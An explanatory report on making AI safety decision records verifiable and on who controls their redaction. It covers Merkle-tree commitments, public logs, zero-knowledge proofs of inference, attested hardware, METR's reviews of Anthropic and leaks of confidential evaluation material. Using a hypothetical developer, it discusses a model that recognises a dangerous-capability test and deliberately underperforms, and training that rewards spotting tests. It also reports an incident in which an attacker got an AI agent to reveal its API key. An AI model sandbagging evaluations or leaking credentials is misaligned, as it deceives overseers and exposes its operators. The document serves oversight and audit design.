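### One item out of 1,024

A decision record contains many documents, and few recipients should see all of them. If Marlow hashed the whole record as one file, a customer would need the whole file to check the hash. A Merkle tree lets a recipient check one document without seeing the others.

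Suppose Marlow divides its record into 1,024 items. They include the transcripts of the 200 attempts to beat its misuse filter, the training settings, the dissenting memo and the sign-off. Marlow builds the tree as follows:

1. It makes a separate commitment to each item, with a fresh random number every time.
2. It joins the 1,024 commitments in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 512 hashes.
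3. It pairs and hashes those in turn, and keeps going until, after ten rounds in all, a single hash remains. This is the root, and Marlow publishes it.

A change to any item would change the root.

Suppose the memo is item 613. To show a regulator that the memo belongs to the record, Marlow hands over the memo, its random number, its position and ten hashes. The first hash is the commitment to item 614, the memo's partner. The regulator hashes the two commitments together, combines the result with a hash covering items 615 and 616, then with one covering items 609 to 612, and so on up to the tenth hash, which covers items 1 to 512. If the final result equals the published root, the memo was part of the record.

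Proving that one item belongs to a record of 1,024 takes ten 32-byte hashes, or 320 bytes. The hashes represent the other 1,023 items without revealing their contents. The proof grows slowly as the record gets bigger. For about a million items, it would take 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

The fresh random numbers matter because the regulator also receives the commitment to item 614. If that item were a one-line test score and Marlow had added no random number, the regulator could find the score by guessing. If Marlow had used the same random number for every item, opening the memo would reveal that number, and the regulator could again guess the score.

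Marlow could use the same method for a redacted report by treating each paragraph as an item. In the public version, Marlow would replace each redacted paragraph with its commitment and publish the random numbers for the remaining paragraphs alongside their text. Readers could then compute the root themselves. If a reviewer who had seen the private version confirmed that it had the same root, readers would know that Marlow had removed paragraphs but had not reworded any. In August 2026, Anthropic's public and private reports described the speed-up of its research differently. A check like this would have shown that the texts did not match, but not which one was more accurate.

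### Timestamps and public logs

A hash has no date attached. To add one, Marlow can send its root to a timestamping authority, an organisation that adds the current time and digitally signs the two together. RFC 3161, an internet standard, describes how. The authority never sees the record, and anyone who trusts the authority can later confirm that Marlow had the record by that time.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes this kind of evidence for the activity of AI agents and states the limits of what it proves. A published hash shows that a file existed in a particular form by the time of the commitment, and that any change since then can be detected. The timestamp therefore gives only the latest date the file could have been written. If Marlow's leaders had decided on March 10 and their staff had written the justification on March 11, a timestamp from March 12 would be genuine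 even though the reasons came after the decision.

Marlow could also collect private timestamps for several versions and show only the one it preferred. A public append-only log makes this harder because anyone can read it, and its operator can't remove or alter old entries without leaving evidence.

The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a system for catching false website certificates. A browser uses a certificate, a digital document, to check that it has reached the real site. Organisations that issue certificates submit them to public logs, and major browsers reject certificates that lack evidence of logging. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

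Each of these logs is a Merkle tree. Its operator regularly signs the latest root and can supply a short proof that the new tree still contains all the old entries in their original order. A dishonest operator could still show different trees to different people, so people who monitor the logs need to compare the signed roots they receive.

A log for safety decision records could work the same way. On March 12, Marlow would post the record's root with the label "Marlow 4, release decision, 1,024 items". An auditor reading the record at Marlow's office would compute the root using software that Marlow did not control, and compare it with the log. The AI Office could do the same with its own copy months later. If both results matched the log, the auditor and the AI Office would know they had read the same version, without exchanging documents or breaking a confidentiality agreement. If the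 AI Office received only part of the record, Marlow could supply the ten hashes for each item.

Checking a file against a committed hash works only if the file is identical, down to the last byte, to the one originally hashed. Saving a document in another format changes its hash, even if every word stays the same. *MathLedger* (2026) describes a system for recording experimental runs that avoids this problem for one of its files by hashing it in a standard layout, with the fields in alphabetical order and no spaces between them.

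### How a company could still cheat

Marlow could commit to a false record. If the model had scored 70% on the virus test, above the company's alarm line of 65%, but someone had entered 58%, the commitment would preserve the false figure. The *MathLedger* paper includes a disclaimer that its evidence does not validate correctness, safety, alignment or legal compliance.

A partial remedy is to commit to the raw data early. Marlow's testing software could commit to each transcript as soon as a run ended, before anyone saw the overall score. If someone later altered a transcript to lower the score, it would no longer match the commitment. *Training Witnesses* (2026) applies a similar idea to training. The developer commits to each step as it happens, and outsiders occasionally challenge a step. Outsiders can also check whether a particular piece of data was used in training, which could help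 establish whether Marlow's new training stage had rewarded the model for spotting tests.

Checking every transcript would be expensive, so an auditor could check a sample. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* recommends choosing random samples from records that the company has already committed to. A company that knew the sample before committing could alter just those records to pass the check. Sampling is much better at detecting widespread falsification than a single false item. If 10 of Marlow's 1,024 items were false and an auditor checked 100 at random, the chance of picking at least one false item would be about 64%. If only one item were false, the chance of picking it would be about 10%.

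A company could also leave items out. A root covering 1,024 items doesn't reveal whether a 1,025th is missing. For test runs, the remedy is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before. If Marlow deleted the third of five runs, the hash in the fourth would no longer match the entry before it. Checking a chain takes almost no time. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), which proposes signed hash chains for records of what AI agents do, reports that verification takes about 97 microseconds, or 13.8 milliseconds in a version that also allows selective disclosure and zero-knowledge checks.

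The chain can't cover a run on a computer that isn't connected to it. If Marlow built the chain only after all five runs had finished, it could leave four of them out. Marlow could also cut unfavourable entries off the end of the chain without breaking any link, unless it had already published a later hash.

The researcher who wrote a memo can check that it is in the record, even though it did not come from testing software. Marlow could give the researcher the ten hashes for the memo on the day it published the root. The researcher could then confirm that the memo was included without showing anyone the text. If Marlow could not supply the hashes, the researcher would know immediately that something was wrong, though complaining might still be risky.

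Marlow could also commit to several versions of a record, such as one that rated the risk as low and another that rated it as high, and later open whichever made it look wiser. Binding does not prevent this, because the record Marlow opened would be one it had really committed to. The remedy is a rule that the company must make one entry for each release in a public log, under its own name, before the model goes out. Later entries would count as dated amendments, and regulators would disregard any commitment outside the log.

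Finally, the company could refuse to open the commitment, or say that it had lost the random numbers. Cryptography can't force it to cooperate, so the main remedy is legal. A contract or law could require the company to keep the record and open the commitment in certain circumstances, such as after a serious incident. Illinois already requires companies to keep their unredacted audit reports for years. If they also had to publish a commitment to each report, officials who later obtained a report could check that it was the original.

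Marlow could also give an encrypted copy to an outside organisation and split the key among five trustees, so that any three could open it together. This would protect against Marlow refusing to open the record or accidentally losing it, but it would add another place from which the record could leak. Even without trustees, a published commitment has some value when a company refuses to open it, because everyone knows that the record exists and that the company is withholding it.

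### Proving a result without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Marlow could use one to prove that its model produced certain answers while keeping the model's weights secret.

Proving that a company still uses the model that was audited depends on a commitment to the model's weights. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* gives the example of an insurance company that passes an audit with one model and then switches to another. If the company commits to its model during the audit, customers can demand proof that the same model produced their results. In the workflow the paper describes, however, the company sees the audit data before it commits. It could train a model to do well on exactly that data, so it is safer to have the company commit before it sees the data.

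South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied zero-knowledge proofs to test scores in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. A zkSNARK is a compact zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the person who made it. Their system proves that a model with fixed, private weights reached a stated level of performance or fairness on public inputs. They demonstrated it on a sample of real models.

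Proofs for language models generally work like this:

1. The developer rewrites the model so that it uses only whole numbers. Ordinary models use rounded decimals, and the results can vary with the hardware and the order of the calculations. A proof needs one right answer at each step.
2. The developer commits to the weights, runs the model on a prompt, and commits to the intermediate results.
3. Software turns the rules of the calculation into equations between polynomials, which hold only if the developer followed every rule.
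4. The checker tests the equations at random points instead of repeating the whole calculation.

The last step works because two different polynomials of degree d can be equal at no more than d points. With a degree of one million and 2¹²⁴ possible points, a false equation would pass a test at a random point with a probability of about 1 in 2¹⁰⁴. The developer can't pick points where a false equation holds, because the software derives the points from a hash of everything the developer has already committed to. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the software also mixes in random values so that the numbers it discloses reveal nothing about the weights.

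Until recently, this was far too slow for large models. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) still described zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than ordinary use of a model. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a workshop on verifying AI development, reports that researchers have been reducing this slowdown over the past two years, and that real-time proofs for the most advanced models look increasingly plausible.

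### FlashProve and Sable

In November, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), such proofs let a provider commit to a model and then prove that this model produced each response. The team tested the prototype on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026) reports that the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. FlashProve needs about nine seconds of computing time per 1,000 tokens on a single H100, a chip common in AI data centres.

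The table compares FlashProve with Sable, a system from MoonMath.ai. The costs for FlashProve come from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The figures for Sable and the description of what each system checks come from Solberg (2026), *Sable*. Solberg developed Sable and so has an interest in the comparison.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
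|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| What a proof checks | By default, only the single token that follows the text | Every token of the reply, including random choices and where it stops |
| Speed on one chip | About 110 tokens a second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Cost relative to running the model normally | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
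| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The relative overheads are not directly comparable, because each team measured against a different way of running its model. Both systems also require setup. FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to a model, but that commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.

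Proving a model's answers on a short test is now practical. Suppose Marlow had a multiple-choice version of its virus test with 200 questions, each short enough for FlashProve, and a model about the size of Maverick. At the measured speed, one H100 could produce all the proofs in about half an hour. An auditor would have to download about 3.8 GB and spend just under an hour checking them. FlashProve's default setting would suit this test because each answer could be a single token, but it would not suit a model that wrote thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering or used outside tools.

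Even then, the auditor would learn only that the committed model had given those answers. If the model had recognised the test and held back, as Marlow's researcher suspected, the proof would confirm the misleadingly low score. The auditor would still have to judge whether the questions and instructions were fair. The scheme that South and colleagues describe also makes the inputs public, which would be a problem for a virus test whose questions must stay secret.

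The whole-number version of a model also differs slightly from the original. Solberg reports that FlashProve's most likely next token differs from that of the standard 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. For Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, the figure is 13.7%. A developer that ran its safety tests on the standard model and its proofs on the whole-number version would be proving something about a slightly different system from the one it tested. To avoid this, it would have to test and sell the whole-number version.

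FlashProve does not check random sampling, which is how a model usually chooses among likely words. It also does not detect when a provider cuts a reply short, because the proof still passes as a proof of the shorter reply. Sable covers both, but each proof leaks a little information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely. Sable is therefore better suited to auditors of open-weight models, whose weights are already public.

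The software itself could be wrong. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the main security properties of FlashProve's protocol. But Pogorelec notes that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the code people run all match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

FlashProve's main use for a safety decision record would be to link the record to the model that customers use. Constantin reports that evaluators could confirm they are testing the model the company serves to customers, and that regulators could check that a provider's chips were running approved models. If Marlow's record identified the commitment to the model Marlow had tested, a customer could check that the same model was answering its questions in June.

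A faster method provides less certainty. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) have the provider put a record of the model's calculation in a Merkle tree and then open only randomly chosen parts of it. This cut the time needed to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds on Llama-2-7B, a small language model, and ResNet-18, an image classifier. As with Marlow's transcripts, the sample could miss a small deviation.

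### Attested hardware

Some chips can sign a statement identifying the program they have loaded, which is called hardware attestation. The statement contains the program's hash, and the chip signs it with a secret key built in by the manufacturer. If Marlow published its testing program and ran it on such a chip, the signed statement could show that the published program, not an altered version, had produced the score of 58%. The virus questions and the weights could stay encrypted while the program ran.

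Attestation usually slows a model down far less than a zero-knowledge proof does, because it needs no polynomial equations. It can also cover long runs and tests with outside tools, though the statement covers only what happens inside the protected system. But the auditor has to trust the manufacturer and the security of the chip. Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, attestation also depends on who controls the computer. This is a serious weakness when the company under review owns the machine, because someone with physical access may be able to extract the key and sign false statements.

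The signed statement is also useless unless someone has read the testing program, because a program that ran the virus test five times and reported only the lowest score would still receive a valid signature.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes relying on a smaller amount of trusted equipment. Devices on the network would record the data passing between the developer's computers and commit to it. Inspectors would later rerun randomly chosen pieces of the work on computers with no outside connection. Under the proposal, zero-knowledge proofs are a fallback that could replace this rerunning if they mature enough.

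### Has a developer committed to a safety record?

It is unclear whether any AI developer has committed to a safety decision record in this way. FlashProve commits a provider to a model, not to the reasons for releasing it. The "digital fingerprint" on the EU's documentation form also identifies a model file, and only authorities receive it.

Computation is unlikely to be the obstacle. Marlow would need 1,024 commitments and another 1,023 hashes to build its tree, which an ordinary laptop could compute in well under a second once the files were ready. Deciding what belongs in the record and keeping exact copies of every file and random number for years would be harder. A company's lawyers might also object, because a commitment would make it much harder to deny later that the company had a damaging memo on the day of the release. Outsiders would want a commitment for the same reason.

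A reviewer can make a commitment without waiting for the developer to act. For example, when METR received each of the two versions of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report, it could have added a random number to the text, hashed the result, and posted the hash in a public log that day. The hashes would have disclosed nothing about the reports, although a cautious reviewer would still want its NDA to explicitly permit posting them. If a regulator later obtained the reports from Anthropic, METR could reveal its random numbers, and the regulator could check that these were the texts METR had read.

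## Who decides what the public may not read?

In nearly every arrangement now in use, the developer decides what the public may not read. An outside reviewer can comment on the developer's choices, and California law limits the developer's grounds for withholding text, but neither gives outsiders a quick way to restore a passage. Researchers have proposed a stricter rule for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, under which a panel could overrule authors who call their evidence too sensitive to publish.

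The choice can mislead readers even when every published sentence is accurate, as happened with Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

### Who has the last word

| Rule | Who decides about a disputed passage | What readers learn about the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The company decides alone | The company | Only what the company chooses to mark or explain |
| An outsider comments | The company | Whether the outsider finds the redactions reasonable |
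| An outsider controls its own report | The company for non-public facts, the outsider for conclusions | Whether the company redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it |
| A statute lists permitted grounds | The company, at the risk of a lawsuit | The nature of a redaction and the reason for it, as far as it is safe to say |
| A panel can overrule the author | The panel, for papers the author wants to publish | A summary of the evidence and the reasons for withholding the rest |

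A company that decides alone can black out a paragraph in the public version or remove it without marking the gap. Readers may never notice an unmarked omission, so they may not know to ask about it as they could about a black bar. Mowshowitz found Anthropic's August risk report moderately reassuring, but only assuming the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

### METR's four criteria

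For its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the planned redactions. The criteria were scope, justification, balance and materiality, and METR reported on each:

1. Scope means what kind of material the company removed, and how much. METR found the redactions relatively small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains models, how its models differ between generations, and the status of internal research.
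2. Justification means whether the reviewer accepts the reasons given in public. Anthropic gave two, misuse and commercial sensitivity, and METR agreed that the removed passages fell under them.
3. Balance weighs the company's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency. METR thought that publishing the missing details would have done little for transparency or safety, and might have done harm.
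4. Materiality means whether a redaction matters to the reviewer's assessment. METR named two that did. One was an estimate of the increase in effective compute used to train Opus 4, and the other was a set of details about how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4.

Justification and balance must be judged separately because a passage can be a real trade secret and still contain something the public ought to know. For example, the settings for the new training stage at Marlow, the invented developer, are a trade secret. If that stage rewarded the model for spotting tests, Marlow could disclose that without publishing the settings.

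METR relied on information the public could not see when it accepted that Anthropic's conclusion also covered Opus 4.1. It recommended that Anthropic summarise this information, and the final report then mentioned that METR had received it. Readers learned that the evidence existed but still had to trust METR about what it showed.

Anthropic had asked only about redactions that were material to METR's disagreements with the report. The details about Opus 4.1 supported a point on which METR agreed, so METR could have left them out of a literal answer. It answered a broader question and included them. Readers of any such statement should check which question the reviewer answered.

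A comment of this kind also covers only what the company presents as a redaction. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in the February 2026 report, Anthropic did not ask it to comment on any specific redactions. The section relied on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey but mostly summarised them. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have left out the underlying evidence. That evidence included the miscounted survey answer, so no redaction mark would have alerted a reader to it.

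### METR's terms from October 2026

METR published a new approach to transparency on October 14, 2026, and applied it to two reports on Anthropic that appeared on November 5. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the reports. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

Under the older terms, which still covered the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed an unwelcome opinion. It has no veto over the risk analysis from METR's embedded team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report on the arrangement.

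Facts and opinions are not always easy to separate. If a reviewer concluded that Marlow's new training stage had made its virus test unreliable, that would be an opinion, but it would also reveal that the stage existed. Marlow could ask the reviewer to remove the reason and say only that the test was unreliable. Readers would then see the conclusion without the reason that makes it persuasive.

Companies also have the right to redact any non-public information, even if it is neither dangerous nor commercially valuable. METR can't restore a redacted passage, but it can tell readers that the redaction mattered, and this threat may discourage a company from hiding something merely embarrassing.

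### California's list of grounds

When a developer publishes a document to comply with SB 53, it may redact only what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The published version must describe the character of the redaction and the justification for it, as far as the concern behind it permits. The developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

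This list is closed, whereas the one in Anthropic's own policy is explicitly incomplete. The closed list does not include embarrassment, the fear that a frank memo will become evidence in court, or the wish to protect candour among staff. A developer could still try to withhold an awkward passage under trade secrets, the broadest ground on the list.

The law has no equivalent of METR's balance criterion, so a developer may make any redaction necessary to protect a trade secret, however strongly the public needs the information. The developer also decides whether a redaction is necessary. The Attorney General would need some reason to suspect an improper redaction before suing over it. Because the developer must keep the original, a court could then compare it with the published text.

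The clause has limited effect because SB 53 requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, not the assessments themselves, and a summary can omit a fact without redacting anything. Marlow could write that its model scored 58% on the virus test, below its alarm line of 65%, and leave out that a researcher doubted the score, without having any redaction to explain. Anyone who objected would have to rely on the law's separate ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

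### A panel that can overrule the author

The proposal for NeurIPS comes from Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. It covers papers arguing that a highly capable model is safe enough, below a threshold of concern or adequately protected. Authors would have to list each such claim, the evidence needed to evaluate it, and one of three levels of disclosure:

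- Public disclosure is the default. Authors release the test prompts, code, scoring rules and model version, so that others can rerun the test. The claim then gets the full weight of an ordinary empirical result.
- Controlled disclosure applies when publication would create a material risk. A confidential panel or approved auditors examine the evidence, and the public gets a summary of the methods and results with the reasons for redactions. The claim counts as strong but qualified.
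- Restricted disclosure applies when even confidential review is not feasible, for example with a live test of whether a model helps people build weapons. Authors may mention the result as context, but they cannot use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or fit for release.

Ordinary reviewers would check that the requested level suits the claim. In a later phase of the scheme, the confidential panel would also check whether evidence submitted for controlled disclosure was sensitive enough to need it, and could overrule the author if it was not. None of METR's arrangements with Anthropic includes a similar power.

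The proposal covers claims like Marlow's statement that its model scored below the alarm line. The virus questions would probably qualify for controlled disclosure. The panel could insist that Marlow publish how many times it ran the test, since that number helps nobody make a pathogen. If Marlow refused to show the questions even to the panel, it could still report the 58% but could not cite it as a reason for the release.

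The proposal does not control what developers release. NeurIPS can reject a paper, but it cannot stop a developer from putting a risk report on its own website, where most of these claims appear. An author who lost an argument with the panel could presumably withdraw the paper. But a regulator or a journalist could still apply the idea that secrecy should weaken a claim to any risk report, and treat a conclusion that no outsider has checked as background information only.

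### One estimate in two wordings

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a test of these rules because it had a public and a private version and METR read both. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports the public position that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa quotes it.

According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's main indicators from figures in the private report. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

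In Anthropic's favour, 1.97 is less than two, and the private version described the central estimate as more likely too high than too low. But a reader of the public sentence could reasonably have imagined 1.3 or 1.5, and would not have known that the company thought the figure might already have passed two. Two also matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress.

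The difference does not fit easily under any of the usual grounds for redaction. Saying that the true figure might exceed two would not give a rival a method to copy or help an attacker. A competitor might learn something from the pace, but "roughly two" would have revealed little more than "not yet by a factor of 2". METR's calculation became public in November even though Anthropic could redact non-public information, so by then the company evidently did not consider the number too dangerous to publish.

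Redaction rules might not have caught this. If Anthropic rewrote the sentence, there was no gap to mark. If it deleted the qualification and marked the deletion, readers would have known something was missing but could still have taken the remaining sentence as the company's whole view. A reviewer has to compare the meaning of the two versions as well as check the marked redactions.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

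METR read the private report as part of a much larger assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on it at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

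Anthropic gave METR data on each stage of training and the computation it used, benchmark scores for internal models, its own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts of a future model's metrics. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself, so it had to rely on Anthropic's scores for them.

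Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team wrote that it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate compares Anthropic's rate of improvement with its own earlier rate, whereas the August figure compared the speed of its research with how fast the work would go without AI, so the two could differ and both be right.

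The main public evidence is a composite benchmark score, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that since October 2025 this score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, which would mean roughly two years of past progress in one year. The figure is much less certain than it looks:

| Analysis | Estimated pace, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
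| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Same analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or method, and most of the alternative methods fit the data about equally well. METR offered two explanations for why the figure was lower when all developers were included. Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its models' abilities, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make the later rise look steeper.

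METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That would be 0.72 of the extra 0.9 in the main estimate, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. METR was much more confident that the acceleration was not explained by Anthropic increasing its training computation faster than before.

The access did give the public some new evidence, above all the unreleased models' scores. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a reader who saw only the released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models' scores make that argument much harder to defend.

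### What METR could not publish

METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk with the public, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would keep progress from accelerating further. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outside experts can still argue about the benchmark scores, but they have little evidence for judging whether a shortage of chips or good ideas will soon slow the company down. For anyone deciding whether to act now, the likelihood of a slowdown may matter more than whether the current figure is 1.7 or 2.

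Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the company's co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer, conceded on X that they would make the assessment harder for outsiders to verify. He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help rival laboratories speed up. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

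The reason is plausible for much of this material. A rival could use a chart of which training stage produced the largest gains to decide where to spend its money, and faster progress elsewhere could harm people who have no stake in Anthropic's profits. But the same redactions protect the company's commercial position, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the text Anthropic removed for each purpose. McCandlish is also one of the two people who decide whether Anthropic's own risk assessments are adequate. An independent person with access to the full text could better judge whether the company had removed too much.

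In October, Anthropic described a somewhat different arrangement, in which embedded evaluators would share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. Three weeks later, readers received METR's conclusions without most of the best evidence.

METR partly made up for this with a table of the important evidence it was and was not able to discuss. Because the table lists specific gaps, a legislator or another reviewer could ask Anthropic for a particular item. METR also said it had described every redaction important to its conclusions, either in the table or where the redaction occurred in the text. Some descriptions had to be vague because METR found that describing certain redactions clearly would have revealed sensitive information.

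News reports shortened the findings further. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised them as AI development moving about twice as fast as a year earlier. That is a fair summary of the central estimate, but someone who read only that line would not know about the range from 1.3 to 3 or the missing evidence.

### What a materiality statement tells a reader

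A materiality statement is a reviewer's public statement of whether redacted material affected its conclusions. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Sato, a METR staff member, listed the redactions in an online comment: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato said that none of them affected METR's conclusions. In November 2026, METR said nearly the opposite about Anthropic.

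If a reviewer states that the redactions did not matter, readers who trust that statement can judge the published argument more or less as it stands. They may still find the argument weak, but they know the reviewer was not relying on something better in the redacted text. A list like Sato's also lets them check whether the statement is believable, since long extracts from a model's reasoning could easily be relevant in one evaluation and trivial in another.

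When the redacted evidence did matter to a conclusion, a weakness in the public argument doesn't refute that conclusion. Even if someone showed that METR's benchmark data fit an acceleration of only 1.1, METR could still have good private reasons to believe in a figure near two. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that there is a stronger case than the one it was allowed to make. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. The redactions also deprived the public of the opinions of other experts, who might have interpreted the evidence differently.

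A reviewer can also truthfully say that a redaction did not affect their conclusion when the redacted material greatly changed their estimate of the risk. Suppose a reviewer estimates from Marlow's public record that there is a 10% chance the model is actually above the alarm line, then raises the estimate to 35% after reading the researcher's redacted memo. The reviewer still concludes that the model is probably below the line, but a regulator who would have delayed the release at 20% needed to know about the memo.

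Similarly, in the October 2026 review, private examples lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring without changing its overall conclusion. Readers learned about the change only because METR described it. A more useful materiality statement would therefore give, for each main claim, the direction and rough size of any change in the reviewer's confidence. A statement such as "the redacted evidence made us more worried about monitoring" gives an attacker very little help, though a company might object that it reveals too much.

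The statement also covers only material the reviewer saw, so it cannot account for a test run that the company never mentioned. Readers cannot use it to judge whether the reviewer understood the hidden evidence correctly, which other experts could ordinarily check by examining the evidence themselves.

### The securities filing

In early November, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its policy's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) lists two conditions for meeting the threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and it must be plausible that AI automating the research is the cause, rather than faster growth in computation or other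 inputs.

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not read the unredacted text. On November 6, working from the public report and the policy, Cotra judged that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. The METR team that reviewed the August risk report had taken the more cautious view that the July models had plausibly crossed it. So the redactions did not prevent an informed outsider from reaching a firm opinion, though Cotra could not check the evidence METR valued most.

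On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold. It attributed this to what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not to what it had observed from current models.

The policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress, but "not yet by a factor of 2" in the August sentence described only the present. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether Anthropic had met the threshold without also knowing what it expected. Even if AI had sped up research by 1.97 times, the company could have met the threshold by expecting a doubling soon.

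Investors also have a legal protection that readers of a voluntary risk report lack. US securities law treats a fact as material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and a company that omits a material fact from its filing can be sued. This legal test depends on what the reader needs, while a reviewer's materiality statement depends on what changed the reviewer's mind. But the legal test does not require a company to publish all its evidence. METR received forecasts of a future model's metrics during its eleven weeks at Anthropic, so its staff were better placed than most investors to judge whether the company's expectations were reasonable.

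## How does confidential safety material leak?

Confidential material can leak when hackers break into a recipient's systems, when staff take it to a new job or pass it on deliberately, when a court or government body demands it, or when readers work out what a redaction hides. An NDA binds only the people who sign it, so it cannot stop a hacker or a court order. The best-documented leaks come from financial and medical regulators, which have held companies' secrets for much longer than AI evaluators have.

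### Hackers at the recipient

METR holds unpublished information about several AI developers, so a thief can attack METR instead of the developers. METR (2026) reported two security incidents from that year and believes the attackers accessed no sensitive information in either.

In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server that should have required a Google login. The researcher had used AI to write the app, and a flaw in it silently turned off the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker got one of the agents to reveal its API key, the credential that lets software use a model. The key worked only on public models. Over three weeks, the attacker used it to consume about $600,000 of credits that a developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use so much computation and it had no bill to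 pay.

In May, hackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to advanced models, probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing their logins. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases through a public website. A bug could have let an attacker read unpublished test data, and METR had mistakenly put some data from sensitive models in that database. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. The hackers had probed the same part of the site, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug.

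METR is fairly candid in its account, admitting, for example, that it took the faulty service offline and restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. It has since hired a security lead and separated its public websites from its internal systems. Its SOC 2 report covered only the design of its controls on one day in August 2025, so it could not have revealed either mistake.

Regulators are attractive targets because many companies send them secrets. In 2016, a hacker broke into EDGAR, the system companies use to file documents with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to the SEC (2019), Oleksandr Ieremenko took test files, which companies could submit to check that the system would process their real filings. Some of these files contained actual unpublished earnings. Traders used the stolen figures before at least 157 earnings announcements and made at least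 $4.1 million.

Fortune (2019) reported that the SEC disclosed the intrusion in September 2017, when it realised that traders might have used the data. In January 2019 it brought civil charges against nine defendants, and prosecutors announced criminal charges against Ieremenko and another man. Companies that had put invented numbers in their test files would have lost nothing. An AI developer can similarly ask whether a recipient needs the real text of a document or only a description of it.

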